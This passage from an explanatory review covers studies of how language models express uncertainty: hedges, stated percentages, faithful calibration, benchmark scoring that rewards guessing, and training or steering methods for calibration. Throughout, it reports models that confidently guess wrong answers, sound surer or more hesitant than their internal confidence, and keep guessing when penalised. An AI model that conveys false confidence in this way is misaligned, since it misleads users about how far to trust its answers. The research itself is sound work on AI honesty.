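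When the question was underspecified, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, with little variation between models. Otherwise they guessed. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0% for underspecified ones, but the wording hardly changed. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to underspecified questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to underspecified questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption, as a reply to the shopper might by beginning "Assuming you mean the icon in the address bar".

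The exact figures deserve some caution. The two raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers later recoded 247 labels in an AI-assisted review. The raters also had mediocre agreement on hedging at first (0.498, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they agreed perfectly only after rereading the definitions and rescoring the hedging. Because "likely" fell in the middle level, a broader definition of a hedge would lower the 75.3% figure. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The researchers switched reasoning off for the two Gemma models and set it as low as possible for the other three. They tested no proprietary models and asked no questions about computer security.

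The study also shows that safety warnings differ from hedges. The same models answered 50 safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. Their answers included a safety caveat 90.8% of the time when the user gave no identity and 99.2% of the time when the user claimed to be a patient. On the factual questions, the models hedged about 17% of their answers. The two sets of questions are too different for a strict comparison, but a model can clearly give warnings often while seldom expressing doubt about its own answers. Including a caveat in nine out of ten answers also does little to help users identify the bad ones.

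The evidence on commercial chatbots is less systematic. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were generally right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, but on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether their answers were right or out of date. That is a general impression, not a count of hedges, but it fits what Sadi and colleagues found.

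### Confidence stated on request

A user can also ask how sure the model is, and the model may reply with a percentage, a point on a scale or a phrase such as "fairly sure". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. It also cites evidence that models are less likely to explain probabilities when the situation is severe or the user sounds anxious. Both may well be true when a user has just typed a password into a phishing site.

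Newer models can still be confident when they are wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* covers RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from Ashoka University in India. Sixteen models diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and they could also answer "I don't know". A correct diagnosis at high confidence earned full points, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758 out of 2,000, while a panel of radiologists scored 988.7. Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses but scored lower than Claude Fable 5. The researchers said that several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

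Phrases are harder to score than numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to convert phrases into numbers: use people's ratings of each phrase, learn the conversion from a small set of examples, or have another model judge the phrase in context. It cautions that stated confidence may reflect a style the model has learned and can therefore change with the wording of the prompt.

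Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with stated numbers. They collected people's ratings of 10,000 uncertain sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100, and trained a small program to predict such ratings. They then used the program to score the hedges of ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, against the correct answers on SimpleQA. These are the averages of the ten models' scores:

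| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, with no instruction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Hedges, when told to hedge if uncertain | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Number stated on request | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Without an instruction, hedges were again barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding one instruction made them about as informative as a stated number. Calibration also improved, but the average error was still very poor at 41 percentage points. Semantic entropy, the measure based on repeated answers, had an average AUROC of 0.73 on the eight models for which the researchers computed it.

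The gains varied widely between models. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5's rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. The researchers also counted "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence when they computed AUROC, so some of the gain may come from models declining more often rather than hedging better.

Converting words into numbers is also a weak point. The researchers removed ratings that seemed unreliable, then tested their program on the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. People largely agreed on these sentences, which makes the task easier than it would be in ordinary conversation. The researchers acknowledge that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another 70%.

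### Faithful calibration

All these comparisons are with the facts, but researchers can also compare a model's wording with its internal confidence. Faithful calibration is how closely a model's expressed confidence matches its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

The difference matters most when a model is confident and wrong. Suppose a model has learned "look for the lock" from old web pages. It answers the shopper with "The padlock means the site is safe", and it repeats that claim in 20 further attempts. Its wording matches its confidence, so its faithful calibration is perfect, but the shopper could still lose her money. Suppose another model answers "The padlock doesn't show who runs the shop" without a hedge, but contradicts this in half of its further attempts. The answer is right, but the wording overstates the model's confidence.

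Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithful calibration in 16 models, among them GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They used ten sets of questions on subjects including general knowledge, science and mathematics. A judge model, also Gemini 2.0 Flash, split each reply into separate claims $A_1, \dots, A_N$ and gave each a score for decisiveness, from 0 to 1, according to how sure it sounded. For internal confidence, the researchers drew 20 more replies and had the judge check whether each one supported the claim. A reply that supported it counted as 1, one that didn't address it as 0.5, and one that failed to support it as 0. The faithfulness of the whole reply is

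$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model replies, "The padlock shows that your connection is encrypted, so the shop is probably genuine." It states the part about encryption flatly and repeats it in all 20 further replies, so that claim has a decisiveness and a confidence of 1. The second claim, "probably genuine", has a decisiveness of 0.7, and 6 of the 20 replies support it, 4 don't mention it and 10 contradict it. Its confidence is $(6 + 4 \times 0.5)/20 = 0.4$, and the whole reply scores $1 - (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.85$. This is a high score even though the second claim is bad advice.

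A plain average of these scores would flatter a model that always sounded sure on a test where it usually was sure. The researchers therefore sorted replies into ten groups by internal confidence and gave each group equal weight. The resulting score is called cMFG, for conditional mean faithfulness generation. If internal confidence is $v$, a model that states everything flatly gets a faithfulness of $v$, and its overall score is

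$$\int_0^1 v\,dv = 0.5$$

Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54. Liu and colleagues found that many replies had no hedges, even when the model was very uncertain. They then tried four simple instructions to express uncertainty, but even with the best one for each set of questions, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62.

MetaFaith is a method for writing better instructions. In its most successful version, the prompt describes the model as highly sensitive to its own confidence and gives examples of hedging language. This raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple one. People comparing replies preferred MetaFaith's to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time. On PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction,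 0.68 to 0.69 when the prompt included hedging language but not the description, and 0.75 with both.

These scores look less impressive next to a model that attached the same "maybe" to every claim. If that "maybe" had a decisiveness of 0.5, the model would score

$$1 - \int_0^1 |0.5 - v|\,dv = 0.75$$

Hedging every answer equally would match GPT-4o-Mini's best result without helping readers tell firm claims from shaky ones. MetaFaith may not work this way, but cMFG alone can't rule it out. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence would be a better test, because uniform hedging can't raise it. Liu and colleagues report such correlations for the simpler prompts, calculated from averages across the question sets. The correlation was below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

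They also tested whether methods designed to match confidence to the facts would make wording more faithful. Two of the methods lowered four models' faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. A third, which rescales the model's probabilities, had mixed effects. Improving one kind of calibration therefore does not guarantee improving the other.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer a possible reason the two are hard to bring together in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*. They trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The predictions followed actual accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model's answers concentrated on one option. A model trained this way on trivia might therefore report high confidence in outdated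 padlock advice just because it gives that advice every time.

### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning

A model's hedges could still be informative if it used them in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, people would misread it at first, but they could learn what it meant. There is some evidence that models and people use these words differently. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) reports that models often attach different percentages than people do to words such as "maybe", "probably" and "almost certain".

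*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists mean probabilities for phrases that GPT-4o used on a set of science questions. "I think" averages 0.71, "almost certain" 0.68 and "I'm confident" 0.65, which is nearly the reverse of the order an English speaker would expect. But the differences between individual phrases may be mostly noise, since "pretty sure" averages 1.00 and "I'm pretty sure" only 0.74, and the list includes "because" and "can", which don't normally express doubt.

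Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested the idea of a private code. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, again estimated from repeated replies. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the value of "probably" would be 0.8. A reader who knew these values could translate the model's hedges into confidence levels, if the values held for new questions.

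These translations were fairly accurate for new questions of the same kind, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. Across different kinds of question, the error ranged from 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A translation learned from geography questions might therefore be a poor guide to what "probably" means in an answer about phishing.

Models tended to rank their hedges in the same order from one dataset to another, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Excluding that option lowered the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no drop. For most models, the presence of a hedge seems to be more informative than its wording, so the shopper has little reason to distinguish "probably" from "I think".

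### Reasoning that sounds hesitant

Reasoning models might be expected to do better, since they write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including non-reasoning ones for comparison, on five sets of mathematical, scientific, legal and other reasoning problems. They scored the steps of the reasoning rather than the final answer, using three estimates of internal confidence. The first used token probabilities, the second combined those probabilities with hidden states, and the third used repeated continuations of the reasoning from the same point.

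An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had average faithfulness scores of 0.77, 0.78 and 0.66, depending on the estimate. These scores use a modified cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows, so they aren't comparable with MetaFaith's. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model's reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68, but it was correct only 6.3% of the time.

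The most revealing comparison was between models with the same base, before and after training on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training, and its reasoning contained more hesitation and self-correction. Its internal confidence changed much less, rising from 0.91 to 0.93 on one estimate and falling from 0.91 to 0.82 on another. Faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.64 on the first estimate and from 0.85 to 0.68 on the second. The model's wording now expressed much more doubt than its internal confidence justified, so readers who take "wait, let me check that" as evidence of real doubt may be responding to a habit of style.

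The result also depends on how internal confidence is estimated. Decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities across whole reasoning texts, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated continuations. A model may not have a single internal confidence for its words to match.

### Does prompt wording explain the conflicting results?

The studies seem to disagree about whether a model will express doubt properly if told to.

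| Study | What it scored | Standard of comparison | Effect of telling models to express uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues | Answers | Correctness | Not tested |
| Tao and colleagues | Answers | Correctness | Average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Liu and colleagues | Claims in answers | Agreement among repeated replies | Modest gains from simple instructions, larger ones from MetaFaith |
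| Liu and Cohan | Individual hedges | Agreement among repeated replies | Instruction present in the main tests, but meanings still shifted between tasks |
| Gani and colleagues | Steps of reasoning | Three estimates of internal confidence | Average change close to zero |

Different prompts account for part of the disagreement. An instruction to express uncertainty usually helps with ordinary answers, so a study without one will find less useful hedging. The exact phrasing of a simple instruction matters much less. Liu and colleagues tested four versions and found nearly equal effects. MetaFaith's longer prompts did better, but when Gani and colleagues tried one on reasoning models, it improved accuracy and hardly changed faithfulness.

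The model matters too. The same instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal and GPT-5 very little. Results also depend on whether the test covers the final answer or the reasoning. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5 hedged its final answers more reliably when it first reasoned for about 1,000 tokens, which is compatible with Gani and colleagues' finding that reasoning text can itself be needlessly hesitant.

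Some of the conflict comes from how studies score wording. Yona and colleagues concluded in 2024 that hedges did not match internal confidence, whatever the prompt. When Liu and colleagues tried that study's scoring method on short answers, its correlation with human ratings of hedges was only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for their own method. An inaccurate measure of decisiveness could hide a real improvement. A measure based on the average gap between wording and confidence can also improve just because a model becomes more tentative about everything. AUROC doesn't improve for that reason, so the gain that Tao and colleagues found is better evidence that an instruction can produce informative hedges, at least on short factual questions.

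### How much should a model hedge?

Models that express too little doubt could hedge more, but the added hedges can easily be uninformative, as Qwen2.5-7B's hesitant reasoning was, and they can also be tiring to read. If every sentence of a ten-sentence reply contains a "may" or a "possibly", the reader has to work out which doubts matter. A shopper who sees the same caution under every answer will probably learn to skip it.

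Hedging can be evasive, too. "It may or may not be safe, so consider consulting a professional" can never be wrong. It protects the company that runs the model more than it helps the shopper, who still doesn't know whether to enter her card number. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages the company's Granite models, says that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful either.

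Some security advice should not be hedged. If someone asks whether to read out a login code to a caller who claims to be from the bank, the right answer is "No". "Probably not" would be worse, because the caller will be trying to persuade them to share it.

These are good objections to hedging every answer, but not to hedging only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 security answers, 20 of them wrong. If it hedges all 100, the user has to check all of them or ignore the hedges. If it hedges none, she doesn't know which to check first. If it hedges 30, including 16 of the wrong ones, she can find most of the mistakes by checking just those 30, and 94% of the other 70 will be right.

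Current models match their hedges to their own uncertainty only weakly unless told to, and even perfectly faithful hedges would miss the mistakes a model makes with complete confidence. For those mistakes, a developer could add a warning to the kinds of claims that go out of date, such as what a browser's icons mean, however sure the model is. On every answer, the warning would be just another disclaimer, so it would have to be limited to those claims.

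Hedges are also more useful when they specify what is uncertain and how to settle it. "This might not be safe" gives the shopper nothing to do. "I can't tell whether that padlock belongs to your browser or is just a picture on the page, so check whether it's in the address bar" expresses as much doubt, but she can resolve it in a few seconds.

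## Why answers sound surer than they should, and attempts to change it

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that the wording of each answer leaves out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. A reader who saw all three replies would conclude that the model was guessing, but couldn't tell this from the date in a single reply.

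Researchers have proposed three reasons why language models' answers sound surer than they should. Tests of language models may reward guessing, human raters may mark down replies that express doubt, and the signals inside a model that track its accuracy may have little effect on the confidence it states. All three could affect the same model.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, begin with pre-training. They argue that a base model would state falsehoods even if every document in its training data were true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Mistakes in sorting therefore imply mistakes in writing, and for a well-calibrated base model

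$$\text{rate of false statements} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of sorting mistakes}$$

Models seldom make such mistakes in spelling, because it follows patterns they can learn. They can't work out a birthday this way, since nothing about a person's name shows which date is right. For such arbitrary facts, the researchers show that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, it should do better on a famous software flaw discussed on thousands of pages than on one mentioned only in a single manufacturer's bulletin.

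This does not make invented answers inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything, although it would imitate its training text very poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, points out that language models can abstain too. Sometimes abstaining is the only good option. For example, the researchers describe a request to decrypt a message without the key, which is infeasible if the encryption is sound.

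Post-training could therefore teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two assistants take a security test of 100 questions and both know 60 of the answers. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. The guesser scores 70 and the abstainer 60, even though the guesser gave 30 wrong answers and the abstainer gave none.

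The argument also depends on how developers use test scores to choose training data, algorithms and finished models. If they favour whatever scores higher, they will tend to favour models that guess. Some tests target invented answers, but the researchers doubt that a few such tests can offset the many that reward guessing.

They propose that tests charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$. Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when

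$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds $t$ can set $L = t/(1-t)$, which makes the right-hand side equal to $t$. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, and one with a 70% chance has $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$. In the security test, the guesser's score would fall to $70 - 3 \times 30 = -20$, and the other assistant would still score 60.

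The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, but a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. They call this an open rubric.

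### Whether the tests have changed

The 2025 paper examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers suspected it would still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented content.

By 2026 little had changed. The *Nature* version still found that the vast majority of popular tests used right-or-wrong grading. It cites one exception from a leading developer, the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is a report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.) The net score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. The radiology test RadLE 2.0 and ConfidenceBench also penalise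 confident mistakes. But these are specialised tests, and Kalai and colleagues want penalties in the main ones.

Models with similar accuracy can still differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. According to the *Nature* paper, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

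### Four models on the same questions

Hallucination rates from two system cards are comparable only if the developers used the same questions, gave the models the same tools and defined abstention the same way. Kalai and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a check in which each model answered a question twice and then, in a separate query, judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained.

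The shares in this table are calculated from the paper's scores. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, so the score equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Rounding could shift the shares by about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
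| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by 30 percentage points and lowered its accuracy by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but would adopt it for all four if each error lost a point. The scoring also affects how the models rank. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least accurate, but it abstained on a third of the questions and moved ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 under the one-point penalty. The researchers warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of models because they used default settings and did not equalise costs.

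They then repeated the test with the scoring rule in the prompt. When the prompt gave credit only for right answers, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a one-point penalty, scores under that rule rose from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if it had abstained on every question.

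That result is also the main problem for the scoring explanation. The argument describes an ideal test-taker, but these models kept guessing after the prompt removed the reason to guess. Training under the old scoring may have left a tendency to guess that a prompt cannot undo, or the models may be poor at estimating their own accuracy. To find out which, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with penalties for errors and one without. Claude Opus 4.5's many abstentions also suggest that a developer can produce a more cautious model without any change to the main benchmarks.

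The argument explains guessing better than it explains missing hedges. A grader looking for "Port Vila" may well accept "probably Port Vila", in which case the hedge doesn't lower the score. Human ratings explain the wording of answers more directly.

### Raters and hedged replies

Developers often train chat models on people's choices between pairs of replies. A common method is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer, and then adjust the chat model so that its replies score highly. If the people choosing dislike hedges, the chat model learns to leave them out.

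In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias at several stages of training. They gave multiple-choice questions to nine models that are now several generations old. One question was about the output length of SHA-1, a standard function for checking that data has not changed. Most prompts asked the models to indicate how certain they were. Replies with phrases such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time, and replies with phrases such as "I'm not sure" 32%. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and models trained on human preferences did the opposite.

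They also tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The replies they describe were openings such as "I think it's", without the name of a city, so the scores may not apply to complete answers.

The bias was much weaker in the preference data behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged replies 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Raters seem to have mildly preferred plain wording, which fits the later finding by Sadi and colleagues that most wrong answers are ordinary sentences. Plain wording can still convey confidence,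 though. In a small experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

These comparisons do not show that raters objected to the hedges themselves. Hedged replies were wrong more often in the researchers' tests, so raters may have rejected many of them for being worse answers. One of the four datasets was also synthetic. A better test would ask raters to compare two replies that differ only in a hedge, and would test right and wrong answers separately.

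Newer evidence is mixed. Preference training harmed calibration in the comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, but people liked MetaFaith's replies, which suggests that they can appreciate a well-placed hedge. This doesn't show that people prefer hedged replies to plain ones, because Liu and colleagues did not offer plain replies as the alternative. Preference training also has benefits. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions, which might include the belief that a padlock icon makes an online shop trustworthy.

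### From internal signals to stated confidence

A model's hidden states may contain good information about its accuracy that has little effect on the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this on three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They had each model answer each question 50 times and measured the share of correct answers. They then trained a probe to predict that share from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured share at 0.80.

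The researchers asked the model how confident it was, as a percentage, that it could solve a problem, and told it not to attempt the solution. They then trained a second probe to predict that percentage. Each probe's weights define the direction in which changing the hidden state raises the probe's reading fastest. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the accuracy and confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so pushing the hidden state in the direction of higher accuracy would hardly change the reading for stated confidence.

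Right angles are less remarkable here than they sound, because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size are nearly always close to perpendicular. The finding is that the two directions are about as unrelated as random ones. Miao and Ungar checked this with sets of ten directions for each quantity and found average angles of 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, compared with 79.1 for random sets. But the result depends on the method. When they instead found each direction by subtracting average hidden states, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 in one layer, a weak positive relation.

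When the prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem distorts the model's self-assessment. Their design doesn't establish that explanation. Their printed prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they report reading the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The wording of the prompt alone could have produced the change.

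Their broader conclusion, that models have the information but fail to express it, also goes further than the evidence. A probe shows that researchers with graded answers can extract a signal, but the model itself may be unable to use it. Larger models may also differ, since stated confidence did carry some information about accuracy in the tests by Tao and colleagues.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, summarises work from the same year by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models compute a confidence automatically while they write an answer. They store it in the hidden states near the end of the answer and retrieve it when they have to state a number. The stored signal accounts for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not explain. A percentage given in reply to "How sure are you?" may therefore draw on something the model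 computed earlier. This is compatible with Miao and Ungar's results, since they asked for a forecast, when the model had no answer to assess. A shopper who asks after reading a reply is closer to the situation that Kumaran and colleagues studied.

### Turning stated confidence up and down

Probes only show a correlation, so Miao and Ungar also changed the hidden states to see how stated confidence would respond, a technique called activation steering. They asked the model for a confidence rating on each question under 11 instructions, ranging from very cautious to very confident, and recorded the hidden states. For each question, they averaged the states that led to ratings above 75% and subtracted the average of those that led to ratings below 25%. They then averaged these differences over many questions to get the steering vector, a long list of numbers. Adding the vector to the hidden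 state while the model is writing should raise stated confidence, and subtracting the vector should lower it.

On mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering. It fell to 18% when the researchers subtracted three quarters of a standard dose of the steering vector and rose to 86% when they added the same amount. A vector from mathematics problems also worked on trivia, moving Llama's average between 6% and 77%. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5, whose average on trivia moved between 53% and 64%. Vectors from the base models also shifted the confidence of the chat versions, so post-training had not erased the confidence direction.

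The researchers then combined steering with the accuracy probe. For each question, the probe estimated the chance of a right answer, and the software chose the steering strength that should make the model state that percentage. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5. Answers didn't become less accurate, because the model produced them separately, without steering. Accuracy fell when the researchers steered a model that was solving the problem and rating its confidence in the same reply.

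The method requires access to the model's internals and an extra run for the confidence rating, and the reported ratings are averages over 50 runs. It may also be more useful as an experiment than as a product, because the steered percentage imitates the probe's estimate, which a developer who has the probe could show users directly. Steering hedges would be more interesting, since people read them without asking for a number, but Miao and Ungar steered only stated percentages.

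### Rewards for accurate confidence

A developer can instead change what training rewards. Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and the outcome $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward that subtracts the Brier penalty is

$$R = o - (o - c)^2$$

As with the Brier score itself, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, and it is then $p^2$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40. An answer with a 30% chance would average at most 0.09, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The usual right-or-wrong reward does not depend on stated confidence.

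Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train models to state calibrated confidence, while *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a penalty modelled on the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning.

This reward encourages accurate percentages but not abstention. A model that scores 0 for abstaining would still do better to answer whenever it has a chance of being right, because $p^2$ is then positive. Someone else has to decide what to do with an answer given with 30% confidence. The reward also depends on the answer key. If the key for a set of security questions still recommends looking for the lock, training will teach the model to state high confidence in outdated advice. The percentages may also be less accurate on new subjects, as Yax and colleagues found with trained predictions of accuracy.

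### A failed training run and a partial rescue

In a preregistered study, Cacioli, an independent researcher, tried a simpler kind of training on Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, but only 57.2% of them were right.

Cacioli asked the model 2,000 other trivia questions ten times each and used the number of right answers to set a target confidence for each question. If none of the ten was right, the model should learn to state 5%, and if all ten were right, 95%. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli planned to keep only the questions whose most common answer was right. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. The preregistered run failed, and the plan called for stopping there. Cacioli then trained on all 2,000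 questions and labelled this second run exploratory.

| Result on 1,000 new trivia questions | Before training | Preregistered run | Run on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Answers right | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

In a control run, Cacioli assigned the same targets to the questions at random. The AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement came from matching each target to its question, not from practice in stating percentages.

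After the second run, the model used almost only two confidence values. It gave 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right. Both confidence values are off by more than 17 points, so the model had learned to sort its answers without becoming well calibrated. The sorting could still be useful. Accepting every answer before training would have yielded 572 right answers and 428 wrong ones, while accepting only the 95% answers after training would have yielded about 384 right and 114 wrong. With 1 point for each right answer and a penalty of 3 points for each error, the total score would rise from −712 to about 42.

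The training also halved coverage and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. Wrong answers in the training data probably don't explain the loss of accuracy, because accuracy fell just as much in the preregistered run, which left them out. A probe on one of the model's middle layers separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.837, and required no change to the model.

Cacioli compares the result with an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten answers. That figure isn't a fair ceiling because it comes from counting how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires the answer key. The training targets need the key for the same reason. An ordinary consistency check counts only how many answers agree, so it doesn't need the key.

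On MMLU, which was not part of the training, accuracy apparently rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. Such a large gain in accuracy from 2,000 trivia questions is hard to believe. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, which required a different program to read them, and Cacioli says the result needs replication. The finding that a model won't learn to express low confidence from examples that are almost all confident is better supported.

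### Adding hedges afterwards

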